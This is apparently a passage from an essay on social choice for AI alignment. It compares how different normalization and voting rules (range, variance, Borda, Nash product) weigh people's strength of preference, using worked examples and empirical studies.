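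Money would avoid this problem if the winners actually paid the losers. When the ninety would pay $900 and the ten would accept $500 to give way, a transfer of $700 would leave everyone better off, and nobody would have to compare people's utilities. But users of an assistant don't compensate each other for its defaults, and without the transfer, the dollar totals show only that everyone could have been better off. Gonczarowski and Segev mention the "repugnance of measuring using money" as one reason it is hard to compare people's gains when dividing objects without payments.

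### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines work out what properties a yardstick needs to serve as a common unit. Suppose a person's utility is x + v(y), where x is the amount of one good and y is everything else. An extra unit of the good then adds 1 to utility, however much the person already has. If everyone's utility has this form, a utility gap of 3 equals the value of three more units of that good for each person. Money fails this test if an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more.

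Caradonna and Raines generalize the idea to what they call a *virtual commodity*, which is any systematic way of changing the state of the world in amounts that add up. Write φₜ(x) for the state that results from adding t units to state x. Adding nothing must leave x unchanged, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. The commodity is a unit for someone's utility if, for every state x and every feasible amount t,

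u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

People's utilities are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. This commodity can be a physical good, but adding a unit could also mean multiplying the amounts of all goods by the same factor, or moving some probability from a bad outcome to a good one.

They prove that, given smooth utilities and a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. So there is no common unit if, at some state, no change would benefit everyone. Dana and Omar, for example, have no common unit if asking and stating are the only possible outcomes, because any shift of probability that helps Dana hurts Omar.

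When there is a common unit, the planner should add up the utilities. Caradonna and Raines prove that addition is the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, treats people alike and makes only the comparisons the unit supports. Sen had assumed in his framework that people's utilities share a unit without explaining where it comes from, and this result provides an explanation.

Their theory also suggests an objection to money as a shared unit besides the advantage it gives the rich. Economists sometimes measure a household's welfare by how much money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, one of three households has twice the income of the others and spends 80% of it on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good.

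| Total loss of welfare | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in money at reference prices | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Measured in a common unit | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The common unit here is a proportional increase in all of a household's consumption. By that measure, taxing the first good is better, but the sum of money values is higher when the second is taxed. The richer household's losses have a weight of 3.33 in that sum, compared with 1.11 and 1.33 for the others. Caradonna and Raines object that no virtual commodity could be a unit for all three households' money values, even though everyone's welfare is measured in dollars at the same prices.

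### Several units for the same preferences

Dana and Omar have many common units if ending the conversation is a third possible outcome, because both like it least. The table lists three of them. As before, ending the conversation is worth −5 to Dana and −2 to Omar.

| How the commodity changes a lottery | Dana's gap between asking and stating | Omar's gap between stating and asking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
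| Moves probability from ending to asking | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | State at once |
| Moves probability from ending to stating | 5/5 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 | Ask first |
| Multiplies the chances of asking and stating by the same factor, and reduces the chance of ending | ln(10/5) = 0.69 | ln(5/3) = 0.51 | Ask first |

In the first row, moving from certainly ending the conversation to certainly asking raises Dana's utility by 10 and Omar's by 3. Dividing her utilities by 10 and his by 3 makes this change worth 1 to each. The second row does the same for the change from ending to stating, which is worth 5 to both.

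Both of these rows are versions of the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi left the weights open, and Caradonna and Raines show that the weights depend on which change the planner uses as the unit. Relative utilitarianism is a special case. In lotteries over sums of money, everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, so using a shift of probability from the worst to the best as the unit gives everyone's utilities the same range.

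The third row gives the Nash product, with the outcome that everyone likes least as the fallback. Each person's utility for a lottery is now the logarithm of their expected gain over that outcome. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how each person ranks lotteries, and adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. So the Nash product doesn't need a shared unit for the original utilities, even though it is equivalent to adding up utilities that have one.

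Caradonna and Raines prove that, if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every common unit is one of these two kinds or a mixture of them. This partly answers the charge that Harsanyi had no reason to use the lottery scale, because most other ways of transforming people's utilities would leave them without any common unit.

But the result doesn't determine which unit the operator should use. The rows of the table describe the same two people with the same preferences, yet they give different winners. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units takes further economic or moral considerations. Their theory does make the choice easier to discuss. An operator who uses the first row is assuming that the difference between being asked first and having the conversation end matters equally to Dana and Omar, and people can argue about whether that is fair.

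Caradonna and Raines also don't claim that utilities in a common unit measure what people feel. They prove that two utility functions for the same preferences can share a unit only if they differ by a constant. Suppose another user has exactly Dana's preferences but suffers ten times as much when the assistant states the figures without asking. Any common unit would still give both users the same utility gap between asking and stating.

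## Whether a method made for moral theories suits people

Variance normalization and several of its alternatives come from the study of moral uncertainty, where they are used to weigh moral theories instead of people's preferences. The arithmetic is the same for both. If sixty of a hundred users have Omar's preferences and forty have Dana's, the operator weights the two sets of preferences 60 to 40, just as someone with 60% credence in one moral theory and 40% in another would weight the theories.

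| | People | Moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a scale | Utility | Choice-worthiness |
| What serves as a weight | The number of people with the same preferences | Credence |
| What can take over the decision | A *utility monster*, someone whose preferences are vastly stronger than everyone else's | A *fanatical theory*, which has little credence but enormous stakes |

But the weights mean different things for theories and for users. A theory's weight is its credence, the probability that it is true, and at most one of several rival theories can be true. Users' preferences aren't competing claims about what is true. If the assistant goes against Dana's preference, she loses something, whatever Omar wants.

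The difference matters most in extreme cases. In an earlier example, someone had 0.0001% credence in a near-absolute ban on lying. Similarly, a system might have a million users, one of whom would suffer terribly under its default. A weighted sum can give the ban and the user equal influence. But someone who disregards the ban has a 99.9999% chance of losing nothing, while an operator who disregards the user is certain to hurt her. Limiting the influence of a fanatical theory therefore seems easier to justify than limiting that of a person with a great deal at stake.

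On the other hand, equal say may be easier to justify as a matter of fairness among people, because the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory doesn't apply to them. A user whose wishes never affect the result has reason to complain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want theories to have equal say because someone who is very confident in a theory shouldn't generally have to act in ways that are very bad according to it. The corresponding requirement for people is that a rule shouldn't keep producing terrible results for nearly everyone. This is a reason to cap the utility monster's influence, but not to give everyone exactly the same influence.

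Fairness between people doesn't clearly imply that everyone should have an equal say either. It could instead mean giving equal losses equal weight, whoever suffers them, which would give people with more to lose more influence. A user in pain and a user who is slightly bored deserve equal concern, but few people would conclude that their wishes should count equally. An equal say is easiest to defend when nobody can tell whose losses are larger.

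People can also misreport their preferences, a problem that doesn't arise with theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents to act on several moral theories at once. They point out that it is hard to get people to reveal their genuine preferences, whereas an agent that represents a theory can in principle compute what the theory favors. Finally, an operator can sometimes avoid the comparison by giving Dana one default and Omar another, but someone torn between two theories must choose a single action.

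### Three claims a normalization can make

Suppose the operator sets Dana's and Omar's ranges equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things that such a step could mean:

- It could report a true comparison. The difference between Dana's best and worst options really is as large as the difference between Omar's.
- It could override a true comparison for the sake of fairness. Dana may well care more, but counting all of her extra concern would give her too much influence.
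- It could supply a scale where no true comparison exists, so that the two can reach an equitable agreement. This is one way to understand range voting.

An objection can defeat one of these claims and leave another untouched.

| Objection | Reports a comparison | Overrides one for fairness | Supplies a missing scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's distress shows that her range is larger | Fails | Stands | Fails |
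| There is no fact about whose range is larger | Fails | Fails | Stands |
| Fairness favors whoever has more to lose | Stands | Fails | Stands |

Evidence that Dana suffers more refutes both the claim that the ranges are equal and the claim that they can't be compared. But someone who equalizes ranges for fairness can accept the evidence, because they want to limit Dana's influence even if she does care more. If there is no fact about whose range is larger, the operator has nothing to report or override, which is exactly when a substitute is useful. The idea that fairness favors whoever has more to lose doesn't help an operator who can't tell who that is.

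Duplicate options are another example, because they change people's scales under variance normalization. Nobody's feelings change when the operator splits the referral into a phone call and a letter, so the true comparison between people's strengths of preference can't change either. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to measure that comparison. People who only need an agreed scale could accept it, as long as they settle the list of options before anyone knows who will gain.

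Cotton-Barratt and colleagues only want to know which normalization is best, so they don't choose between the three claims. An operator has to, because the claims call for different responses to new evidence. Suppose a reliable study showed that the wrong default would make Dana miserable and Omar only a little disappointed. The operator should then correct the scale if it was meant to report strength of preference, keep it if it was meant to limit people's influence, and abandon it if it was meant to substitute for such evidence.

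### Whether strength should count on moral questions

Dana's wish to be asked first is about her own conversation, but other preferences are moral judgments about how the assistant should treat everyone. For example, ninety users might slightly prefer an assistant that tells comforting lies to frightened patients, while ten think lying to them is seriously wrong.

The case for counting strength is that a majority's weak preference shouldn't defeat a minority's deepest concern. The ninety would hardly notice if they lost, but the ten would have to rely on something they find abhorrent. Current methods may handle such cases badly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that a "tyranny of averages" may drown out people's distaste for AI systems that simulate being human. It also says that binary comparisons lose the more conditional parts of people's preferences, such as "they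 should never" or "if requested".

One argument on the other side is that strong conviction isn't evidence of being right. If there is a right answer about comforting lies, the operator should give more weight to people who are likely to find it, however strongly they feel. When people make independent yes-or-no judgments, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A fervent user who is right 55% of the time should get a weight of 0.20, and a lukewarm user who is right 80% of the time should get 1.39, about seven times as much. The same formula turned Dana's 95% into a utility gap earlier, but there p was how often she made the same choice, and someone can make the same choice every time and still usually be wrong.

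People can also cultivate strong feelings. If strength counts, a group that meets every week to build up its outrage gains influence relative to one that tries to keep a sense of proportion, even if everyone reports honestly. Range normalization limits this but doesn't prevent it, because people can still learn to see every option as either fine or intolerable. Some cultivated concerns seem admirable, as when someone comes to care about animals after thinking hard about how they live. But in those cases the thinking deserves the weight, and the operator can't tell from a number how much thinking led to the concern.

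Finally, some people refuse to trade a moral value for anything else. If one of the ten would accept a gamble with a small chance of a lie, the operator can work out how bad she considers a lie relative to her other options. If she prefers an ordinary referral to every gamble that includes any chance of a lie, her preferences violate a condition of expected utility theory, and no finite utility can represent them. The operator could treat the lie as infinitely bad, which would decide the matter in her favor, or put it at the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1, which would treat it as a large but finite loss.

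A third possibility is to treat such refusals as constraints on what the assistant may do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who use constraints report who defines them and whether they suppress some groups disproportionately. Constraints can also conflict. If some users insist that the assistant must never lie to a patient and others that it must never frighten one, it will have no permissible response in some conversations.

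These objections are much weaker for preferences about one's own life, where strength shows what a person stands to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction. If most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may be a good way to estimate their enjoyment, but not to decide whether the model should generate the stories, all things considered. The ten users' opposition to comforting lies probably combines a personal preference with a moral judgment. They would dislike having to wonder whether the assistant was lying to them, and that dislike should count according to its strength. They also judge that lying to other patients is wrong, and it is much less clear that the strength of this judgment should count.

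### What an annotator's answer is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train a reward model. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

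Coyne doesn't discuss strength of preference, but the distinction helps show when strength is relevant. The questions in the table follow Coyne's examples, and the last column is an inference from each role.

| Role | Question | What a strong answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | At best, that the designers would feel strongly |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Confidence, which is useful if confident people are right more often |
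| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Part of what the designers want to find out |
| Authority | Should the system take a stance on a political controversy? | Whatever the decision procedure allows it to count for |

In the case of extension, an annotator's own feelings are a distraction, and caring deeply about something the designers don't care about is a mistake. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which openly described its training as aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. When screening annotators, the researchers treated less than 75% agreement with them as a reason for rejection.

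When annotators provide evidence about a community, Coyne recommends that designers train on the percentage of annotators who give each answer instead of the majority's answer, because the designers want to estimate the spread of opinion. A percentage can show, for example, how many people a word offends, but not how much it offends them. If designers want to know that too, the same reasoning supports recording the strength of each annotator's reaction. Measuring how much offense a word causes also requires true comparisons between people, so a normalization that only supplies an agreed scale wouldn't be enough.

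The implications are different when the concern is authority. Coyne compares representative annotators to a "mini-legislature", and legislators normally have one vote each, however strongly they feel. Coyne takes majority rule as the natural starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. But a group that always loses on the issues it cares about most has less reason to accept the results. The legislature could respond by adopting a rule that takes strength of preference into account. Equal say would be a sensible requirement for that rule because legislators have equal standing, and a normalization chosen for this reason doesn't need to measure how the strength of people's preferences really compares.

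A single dataset often mixes these roles. Coyne notes that instructions to make responses "helpful, truthful, and harmless" don't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. A label of "much better" could therefore reflect one person's confidence, another's distress and a third's guess about what the company wants. These labels would still measure different things if they were put on the same scale. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different kinds of question, which would help with this problem.

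### A justification from outside utility theory

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any comparison between people needs a normative justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. Expected utility theory describes how people should act on the preferences they have. It doesn't cover whether those preferences are worth satisfying or whose preferences should count for more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that strength of preference can sometimes be compared between people. They agree, for example, that when one person's refusal to wear a mask makes someone else severely ill, the preference to avoid illness should have more weight than the preference to avoid inconvenience. But this judgment relies on what we know about illness and inconvenience, and the two people's choices between lotteries would not be enough to support it. For shared AI systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer norms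 that the people affected have negotiated or would accept on fair terms. They expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

The best reply is that this objection demands a justification, which some normalizations can provide. Someone who sets people's ranges or variances equal for fairness is openly making a normative claim and can defend it as one. Only someone who claims to report true comparisons could say they need no such defense, and even they may need one if Broome is right that comparing benefits is itself a judgment about how much they count.

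The alternatives need justifying too. A majority vote counts each person equally, whether they are one of the ninety with a mild preference or one of the ten with a strong one. The outcome of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, as with the Nash product's fallback. As long as everyone has to share one default, every choice favors some people over others, even if it is made without comparing how strongly different people feel.

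So an operator can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare. But this doesn't change the main point, which is that no theorem can choose the rule without a moral premise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* likewise treats aggregation rules as expressions of different normative priorities. It suggests that in high-stakes settings, predictive performance may not be enough to justify a rule, and the choice may need public or institutional backing. The people affected could also negotiate over the normalization itself, and they might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which disputes it will decide.

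### Agents that vote on behalf of theories

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting methods into reinforcement learning agents and tested them in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people. In the simplest version, the agent can flip a switch to send the trolley towards one bystander instead. A utilitarian theory counts every harm, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harms the agent causes.

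In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step, it can use part of that budget to vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium that training aims for, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes. The method does not use the Nash product, which multiplies gains.

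With a single dilemma, each theory does best by using its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. The agent became partly sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two dilemmas and the number of people in the second was unknown during the first, because a theory could then benefit from saving votes for the second.

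In a second version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley or, as a compromise, divert it towards two people.

| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor training artifacts, the Nash voting agent never diverted the trolley, because diverting was neither theory's favorite option. *Variance voting* did choose this compromise when the credences were similar. It calculates how good each action is according to each theory, taking later steps into account, then divides each theory's values by the square root of that theory's average variance across the situations the agent meets. If we normalize over just these three options, with equal credences and ten people on the track, the two theories' scores add up to about 0.97 for diverting, −0.43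 for doing nothing and −0.55 for pushing.

Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which both theories rank last, to the simplest dilemma.

| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one bystander | −1 | −1 |
| Hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but having it as an option often changed the decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the agent gives the two theories equal credence, and each episode consists of one decision. Without doomsday, the agent flips the switch when X is 7 or more. Adding doomsday makes the utilitarian theory's standard deviation about 52 times as large, but the deontological theory's only 9 times as large. The utilitarian theory's votes on the original question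 therefore shrink more than the deontological theory's, and the agent would now flip the switch only if there were at least 33 people on the track.

The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting in the same test. Ecoffet and Lehman note that deleting an option that is worse under every theory would solve the problem here, but they don't see how to extend this to more complicated cases.

These are toy environments with invented values, so they illustrate the rules but don't show which is better in general. The results are somewhat discouraging for applying either rule to people. Variance voting found compromises because it used the theories' true values, and an operator can't count on getting true values from users. Nash voting lets each party vote strategically, as people do, but in the single dilemmas its outcomes didn't depend on how much was at stake.

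*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) applied expected choice-worthiness to written moral judgments by combining models based on different ethical theories. The combination fitted common-sense morality better than a single model and performed about as well as Delphi, an earlier system. But the part of the evaluation that relied on Ph.D. students used at most 16 pairs of sentences, and the researchers didn't test moral dilemmas, where the choice of scale is most likely to matter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses people's real preferences instead of ethical theories to compare the welfare consequences of several alignment methods. These preferences concern kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language model responses and trolley problems.

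### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, combine the two problems by using the share of people who favor a moral theory as the credence in it. They then adjust the credences to the situation, separately for each action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient in another room.

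Suppose 60% of people favor utilitarianism and 40% favor a deontological theory. The robot has too little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable. For the insulin's room, one of Szabo and Modgil's methods multiplies the utilitarian credence by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.06, and leaves the deontological credence at 0.4. It then rescales the two to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The robot saves the patient, but with the example's values it would have done so without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6.

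Adjusting credences separately for each action can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. In a second example, 60% favor act utilitarianism, under which the robot calculates the consequences of each action. The other 40% favor two-level utilitarianism, under which it follows rules where they apply and calculates only where they don't. The robot's calculations are now unreliable for both rooms, but a rule about saving lives covers the patient, so the credence in the two-level theory rises for the patient's room only.

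| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (credence × value) | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism (credence × value) | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| **Sum** | **2.2** | **2.61** |

Both theories favor the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of aggregation rules if the adjustments can produce any credences.

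They argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. By their account, every department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because women applied more often to selective departments. The analogy explains how the reversal happens, but it doesn't justify acting on the combined figure. At Berkeley, the figures for each department better showed how the university treated women.

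The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values gives 1 and 0, which leaves its preferences unchanged, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0. This shift wouldn't change the ranking in an ordinary weighted sum, but it can here because the theory has a different weight for each option. Range normalization over the two rooms would remove the conflict, but the conflict could return with a longer list of options. If the insulin and the patient were worth 0.2 and 0.1 on act utilitarianism and 1 and 0.9 on the two-level theory, the patient would win by 0.80 to 0.52, even though both theories value the insulin more.

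If credences are shares of a population, a robot that violates the weak Pareto principle overrules everyone. In Coyne's terms, discounting unreliable judgments makes sense if people's answers are evidence, but if people have authority, they don't lose part of their vote because a case is hard to calculate. Even where the answers are evidence, it would be better to correct the estimate than the credence. If the robot can't tell how many lives the insulin will save, it should use a more cautious estimate in every theory that values saving lives. Both theories might then favor the patient, and the robot could save him without overruling anyone.

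## One moral dispute under every rule

This section uses an invented dispute. An AI system plans meals for a public institution that serves a hundred people, and it must choose one of five policies for all of them. Eighty people mildly prefer cheap meat. The other twenty think factory farming is wrong and care only about whether the meals involve it. Everyone rates each policy from 0 to 100.

| | Each of the eighty | Each of the twenty |
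|---|---|---|
| A. Factory-farmed meat | 60 | 0 |
| B. Higher-welfare meat at a higher price | 56 | 100 |
| C. No animal products | 40 | 100 |
| D. Factory-farmed meat with less choice | 52 | 0 |
| E. Mostly plants, with some higher-welfare meat | 52 | 100 |

Everyone likes B at least as much as C and E, and everyone likes A at least as much as D, so the choice is between A and B. The other three policies still matter because several rules use them to set people's scales.

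### The arithmetic

The raw ratings add up to 80 × 56 + 20 × 100 = 6,480 for B and 80 × 60 = 4,800 for A.

The eighty people's ratings run from 40 to 60, so range normalization gives A a score of 1 from each of them and B a score of (56 − 40)/20 = 0.8. Each of the twenty gives A a 0 and B a 1. B wins with 80 × 0.8 + 20 = 84 points to A's 80.

Variance normalization reverses this result. For the eighty, the ratings have a mean of 52 and a variance of (64 + 16 + 144 + 0 + 0)/5 = 44.8, so the standard deviation is 6.69. For the twenty, it is 48.99. Setting each person's worst option to zero makes the totals easier to read without changing the gaps between them. A then gets 80 × 20/6.69, or about 239. B gets 80 × 16/6.69 from the eighty and 20 × 100/48.99 from the twenty, for a total of about 232.

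In the Borda count, each of the eighty gives A 4 points, B 3 and C none, while D and E share the remaining 3 points. The twenty rank B, C and E level at the top, so each gets the average of 4, 3 and 2, which is 3. A and D get 0.5 each. A wins with 330 points (320 + 10), ahead of B with 300 (240 + 60). A also wins every head-to-head vote.

For the Nash product, suppose the fallback gives each person the value of their own worst option. The twenty then gain nothing from A or D, and the eighty gain nothing from C, so A, C and D each have a product of zero. B beats E because the eighty gain 16 from B and only 12 from E. The full products are enormous, so the table gives their hundredth roots.

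| | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4,800 | 6,480 | 5,200 | 4,160 | 6,160 | B |
| Range | 80 | 84 | 20 | 48 | 68 | B |
| Variance | 239 | 232 | 41 | 143 | 184 | A |
| Borda count | 330 | 300 | 60 | 130 | 180 | A |
| Head-to-head votes won | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Nash product | 0 | 23.1 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | B |

An idealized reward model would give the same result as the Borda count if people always picked the option they preferred and chose at random between options they liked equally. Nash learning would also pick A, because A beats every other option head to head.

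### What each rule makes of the gap

Moving from A to B is a loss for each of the eighty and a gain for each of the twenty, so a rule that adds up scores picks B only if each gain counts as more than four times as large as each loss.

| | Loss for one of the eighty | Gain for one of the twenty | Ratio | Opponents of factory farming needed for B to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
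| Range | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Variance | 0.60 | 2.04 | 3.4 | 23 |
| Borda count | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 29 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 |

The last column shows how many of the hundred people would have to share the twenty's ratings for their side to prevail. A committed minority does better under the rules near the top, and a lukewarm majority does better under those near the bottom.

The ratio of 25 in the first row depends on how people use the rating scale. If the eighty rated B at 34 instead of 56, A would win by 4,800 to 4,720, and nothing in the ratings would show whether they had exaggerated. The twenty couldn't exaggerate in response because they already use the whole scale.

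Normalization wouldn't stop the eighty from doing this. It cancels exaggeration only when someone stretches all their ratings by the same factor, and here the eighty change only their rating of B. Under range normalization, B would become their worst option and A would win by 80 to 20.

Variance normalization gives the twenty less weight than range normalization does. Because the twenty put every policy at the top or bottom, their standard deviation is 49% of their range, close to the maximum of 50%. The eighty's ratings cluster in the middle, so their standard deviation is only 33% of their range. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range therefore shrinks the twenty's gap from five times the eighty's to 3.4 times. As in the case of Sophie and the murderer, range normalization favors moral views that sort actions into permitted and forbidden.

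It also penalizes people who make finer distinctions between options. Suppose the twenty object to A just as much as before but think higher-welfare meat is well short of ideal, so they rate B at 75. B's total under range normalization falls to 64 + 15 = 79, and A wins. The twenty would have got a better result by rating everything except factory farming as equally good.

The Borda count measures the eighty's loss as one place in the ranking, whether they rate B at 59 or 53. It measures the twenty's gain as 2.5 places, but only because of where their ties fall. The points would be the same if the 0 and 100 in the twenty's ratings were 49 and 51.

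The second table omits the Nash product because one opponent of factory farming would be enough for B to beat A. A is that person's worst option, so it scores zero for them, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Likewise, one person who rated B last would eliminate B. With this fallback, the rule lets each person veto their least favorite policy, however little they mind it.

### Changing only the menu

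No rule picked C, but if the kitchen stops offering it, A now wins under range normalization, by 80 to 60. The eighty's ratings then run only from 52 to 60, so B is worth 0.5 to each of them instead of 0.8. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The eighty's dislike of plant-only meals had made the difference between two kinds of meat look small by comparison.

With a broad reference set, C would still count even if the kitchen couldn't serve it. But the set might also include "no meals at all". If everyone rates that at 0, the loss to each of the eighty from moving to B falls from 0.2 to 0.07, while the gain to each of the twenty remains 1, because their ratings already reached 0. Gonczarowski and Segev's version of the rule instead narrows the set by ignoring dominated options. That leaves only A and B, so every gap becomes 1 and A wins by 80 to 20.

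Adding near-copies of D, perhaps with different side dishes, can change the Borda winner from A to B. The eighty rank each copy below B, and the twenty rank it level with A. Each copy gives A and B one more point from each of the eighty, but from each of the twenty, B gains one point and A gains half a point. A's lead of 30 shrinks by 10 with each copy. A and B tie at 600 with three copies, and B wins by 700 to 690 with four.

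Under variance normalization, the same four copies help A. The eighty rate D exactly at the mean of their ratings, so the copies reduce the standard deviation of those ratings from 6.69 to 4.99 and enlarge their scale. The scale for the twenty hardly changes, so A's lead grows from 7 to about 22. Range normalization gives the same totals for A and B with or without the copies.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the frequency of an option can be useful information, which a rule loses if it ignores duplicates. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that people see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. A rule that treats the 99 as one option would choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it. Chooi and colleagues instead use the *proportional veto core*, which lets a group containing a share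 s of the people block an option if they all prefer more than 1 − s of the alternatives to it. Even a small minority can then block the insult.

In the meal example, the twenty could block A only if they preferred more than 80% of the policies to it. They prefer three out of five, so they can't block it. The eighty can't block B either, because they would need to prefer more than 20% of the policies to it, and they prefer exactly one in five. If the system had proposed ten policies and the twenty had preferred nine of them to A, they could have blocked it. As Chooi and colleagues acknowledge, the distribution of options therefore has to be broadly acceptable to the people concerned.

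Finally, suppose the institution already serves factory-farmed meat and the Nash product uses that as the fallback. Every other policy is worse for the eighty, so none qualifies and A stays in place. The rule gave B when the fallback was each person's worst option.

### How often the rule changes the result

The ratings are close enough to the tipping points for the rules to give different results, so the example can't show how often the choice of rule changes the outcome of real disputes. The most direct evidence is in *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), which compares the sum of utilities with the Nash product. The two rules led to different choices in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) from the Moral Machine and 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations and the values, rights and duties that bear on them.

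These rates are low, but they depend heavily on which cases the researchers used. Moore and colleagues also invented scenarios in which three proposals affected three equal groups. When each group's outcome could only be 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8%). When the outcomes were random numbers between 1 and 101, they disagreed about 17% of the time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that on randomly chosen Moral Machine dilemmas, models of different countries' preferences mostly approved the same options. This made aggregation easy, so the researchers also tested options on which the countries disagreed. The rate among real disputes can therefore be much higher than the rate over all cases.

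The comparison also does not address how to scale people's preferences. In the invented scenarios, a dollar or a day of waiting counts the same for every group. Outcomes are always at least 1, so no proposal can be eliminated by a product of zero, as A was in the meal example.

Moore and colleagues asked people which proposal was the best compromise when one had the larger sum of gains and another had the larger Nash product. In one scenario, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while the second would cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Across such cases, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger Nash product. This is some evidence that people like the Nash product's results when everyone's gains are already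 in the same unit.

There is much more evidence about rules that use rankings, and those rules usually agree. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compares five of them on a large collection of rankings, many from sports or from comparisons of cities. Depending on the pair, two rules picked the same winner in 74% to 96% of cases. Agreement was lowest between the Borda count and plurality, which counts only first choices, and highest between two rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. When no option beat all the others head to head, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair except the two elimination rules.

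Results from Austrian elections are similar. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, report rather high consensus among voting rules applied to voters' preferences in 2015, even when some of the rules use ratings.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranks five versions of a small language model using six methods, including the Borda count, the Copeland rule and Bradley-Terry scores. All six give the same order.

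This agreement is weak evidence that a dispute is easy to settle. In the meal example, A beats every other policy head to head, and all five rules in the 2022 comparison would choose it, so the dispute would count as easy. The disagreement appears only when a rule considers how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record.

A few studies do include strength of preference. In *Does the rule matter?*, Darmann and Klamler (2023) surveyed 937 voters outside polling stations in Graz during a 2019 regional election and applied nine rules to their answers. The Greens won under eight of them. The center-right People's Party won under the other, which has everyone vote against one party, because most people who disliked the People's Party disliked the right-wing Freedom Party even more.

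The lower places changed more between rules. Rules that used more detailed preferences helped parties that many people found acceptable and hurt parties that some strongly supported and others strongly opposed. How people voted also affected the result. The People's Party came first in the real vote at those polling stations, but the Greens came first when Darmann and Klamler counted the sincere first choices in the survey, weighted to correct for who took part.

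Different summaries of the same real health ratings can be far apart. *Social tariffs and democratic choice* (Schneider, 2021) examines how 735 people in Britain valued life with extreme pain but no other health problems, on a scale where full health is 1. The mean was 0.24 and the median was 0.43. Some people gave very low values, which pulled the mean down so far that 58% of respondents would have preferred a higher figure.

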